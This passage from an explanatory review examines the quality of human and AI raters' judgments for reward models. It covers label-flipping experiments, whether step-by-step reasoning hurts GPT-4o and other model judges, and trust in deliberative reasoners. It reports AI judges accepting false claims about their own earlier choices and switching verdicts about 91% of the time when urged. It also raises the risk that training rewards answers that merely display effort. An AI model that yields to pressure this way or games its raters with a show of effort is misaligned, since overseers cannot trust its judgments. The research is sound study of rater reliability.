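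The system was 9–12% more accurate than a version without the reflective dialogue, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI to predict a particular person's verdicts. But all the participants labelled the scenarios after the dialogue, so the experiment can't show whether reflection improved the labels. The system may have done better simply because it had more information about each person. The dialogue may also have led participants to apply the rules they had just stated, which would make their labels easier to predict without improving them.

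None of these studies of raters randomly assigned people to judge for a short or a long time. A developer could do so, using some pairs to test whether raters catch a known factual error and others to test whether they give the same verdict when the wording changes. A third group could get extra time and specific steps to follow, which would separate the effect of guidance from the effect of time.

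If raters' verdicts improved, a reward model's overall accuracy, the usual measure, might not show it. Wu trained reward models on a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons after reversing some of the raters' choices. In one kind of model, reversing 10% of them lowered accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. Better verdicts could have a similarly small effect, so a developer should check the verdicts themselves as well as the model's accuracy.

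Wu also found that reversing the closest 30% of comparisons did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30%. This might be a reason to spend extra rating time on close calls, although reversing all of them is an extreme case, since an unsure rater who guessed would still get about half right.

### AI judges that reason before answering

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, and they can tell the models to reason before giving a verdict. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether such reasoning hurts models on six tasks where psychologists had reported that it hurts people. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

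| Task | Direct answer | After step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tell whether a string of letters follows a hidden pattern | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct |
| Find a matching face among five | 64.0% correct | 51.2% correct |
| Learn labels for ten vehicles, including exceptions to a rule | 2.9 rounds needed | 12.5 rounds needed |
| Spot a contradiction between two statements (one of three datasets) | 53.2% correct | 93.9% correct |
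| Judge water levels in tilted cups | 38% correct | 40% correct |
| Choose the best of four apartments (average of three difficulty levels) | 61% correct | 63% correct |

When GPT-4o reasoned about the vehicles, it seems to have looked for a general rule, and it kept getting about eight out of ten right. Without reasoning, it learned to match each vehicle's licence plate to its label. Reasoning also made all six models Liu and colleagues tested less accurate on faces, the classic case of verbal overshadowing, although the drop in one model could have been due to chance.

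Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning didn't hurt models on the apartment task because, unlike people, they could refer back to the whole list of features. But there may be no difference between people and models to explain, since the large 2015 replication of Dijksterhuis's work didn't find that thinking hurts people on this task.

Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. But more recent work also finds that reasoning can hurt. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped models on some kinds of commonsense question and hurt them on others, where the model sometimes abandoned a correct first answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with more failures on questions about what other people believe. Harder questions could explain that correlation,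 as they probably do in chess. However, limiting reasoning length also reduced the failures, which is better evidence that some of the reasoning did harm.

These tasks have right answers and don't involve comparing two replies to a user. They are a reason to test separately, for each kind of question, whether an AI judge does better when it reasons first.

AI judges don't necessarily have stable preferences either. Wu had fifteen models choose between answers and then told them, falsely, that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the mistake. But when one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, had given its choice without reasons, it accepted the false claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. When the experimenter correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, a typical model switched about 91% of the time.

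### Trust in deliberate reasoners

People may trust considered judgments more than they should. Even with only 5.5 seconds to answer and a pattern to remember, De Neys and Raoelison's participants favoured slow reasoners over equally accurate fast ones. This preference therefore seems to be largely intuitive. ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 showed it too, and their ratings differed from people's by an average of less than 0.7 points on an 11-point scale. *Even Intuitive Thinkers Prefer Deliberative Thinkers* (Raoelison and De Neys, 2026), a follow-up with 241 people, again found higher ratings for deliberation.

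In an interview for *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* (Dolan, 2025), De Neys stresses that these studies measured people's beliefs about good thinking, not whether deliberation works. The preference for deliberation also has limits, since Oktar and Lombrozo found that people favour intuition when authenticity matters (*Deciding to be authentic*, 2022).

This preference could lead developers to trust a set of verdicts because raters thought hard about them, without checking whether the verdicts improved. It could also lead raters and AI judges to reward answers that merely look carefully reasoned, which would train language models to display effort. This second risk is a guess, because De Neys and Raoelison's participants rated descriptions of people rather than AI answers. Wu's reward models gave slightly higher scores to longer answers (a correlation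 of 0.16) even before Wu reversed any choices, which hints at this risk, but longer answers may also have been more useful.
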